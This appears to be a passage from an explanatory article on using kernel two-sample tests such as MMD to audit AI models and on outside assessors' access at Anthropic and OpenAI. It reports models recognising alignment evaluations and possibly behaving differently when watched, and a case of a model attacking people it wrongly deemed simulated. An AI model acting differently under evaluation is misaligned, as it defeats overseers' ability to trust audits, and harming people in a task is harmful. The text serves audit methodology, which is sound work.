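UK AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In the worst case, a new version would differ from the old one only when it didn't suspect an evaluation, and it would never suspect one in deployment. The MMD² between the two versions in the audit would then be 0.04², or 1/625, of its value in deployment, and the audit would need about 625 times as many samples. The real increase could be much smaller, because a model can suspect an evaluation and behave the same anyway. In the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence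 & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Anthropic's audit looked for cases in which awareness of a test affected a decision. Internal readouts linked such awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

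A two-sample test suits that question. The null hypothesis is that the model's actions have the same distribution whether or not it believes it is in a test. An auditor could run each task many times, adding signs of a test, such as an obviously invented company name, to a random half of the runs. The auditor would then use MMD to compare the actions in the two halves, shuffling labels only between runs of the same task. The auditor would also have to check that the signs changed the model's level of suspicion, because finding no difference means very little if the model suspects a test in nearly every run anyway. With access to activations, the auditor could instead suppress the internal signal of test awareness and use random changes of the same size as a control.

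Sorting transcripts by what the model wrote about being tested would be less reliable. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A stated belief that the situation is simulated may therefore accompany an attack without causing it.

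MMD can also compare an audit's tasks with real users' requests. A significant difference shows that the audit is unrepresentative, at least in the features the kernel covers. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the model may respond to details that the kernel misses. Replaying real requests would make the audit more representative, though users would have to agree to let outsiders see them.

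### What outside assessors can run

Until recently, outsiders could apply most of these ideas only to open models or to text from an API. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

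OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's alignment evaluations.

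The last column of this table is an inference from the published terms. None of the assessors has announced plans for kernel tests.

| Assessor | Access | Kernel tests it could allow |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's risk teams | MMD on transcripts, and probably tests on activations |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Limited access across training, evaluations and internal deployment | MMD between stages of training, or between evaluations and internal use |
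| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, their raw written reasoning and many past transcripts | MMD on replies and reasoning, including experiments with signs of a test |
| Ordinary customers | Replies through an API | Tests for a changed or substituted model |

Transluce's terms do not mention weights or activations, so computing CKA or HSIC on a model's layers would probably need further permission. Transluce's staff can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

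Access to a model during training could matter most for rare dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, which arose much earlier in development. An assessor who knew which tasks to run could compare successive checkpoints with MMD to find when a model's behaviour changed.

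Employees may be the best source of that knowledge, but OpenAI's programme restricts assessors' contact with them. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

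Both companies can also limit what assessors publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A company might release a p-value more readily than the transcripts behind it, since the p-value reveals few trade secrets. Readers could then see the result of a test the assessor had specified in advance, but could not check the samples. Transluce cannot publish even such a result for OpenAI's internal-only models, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings.
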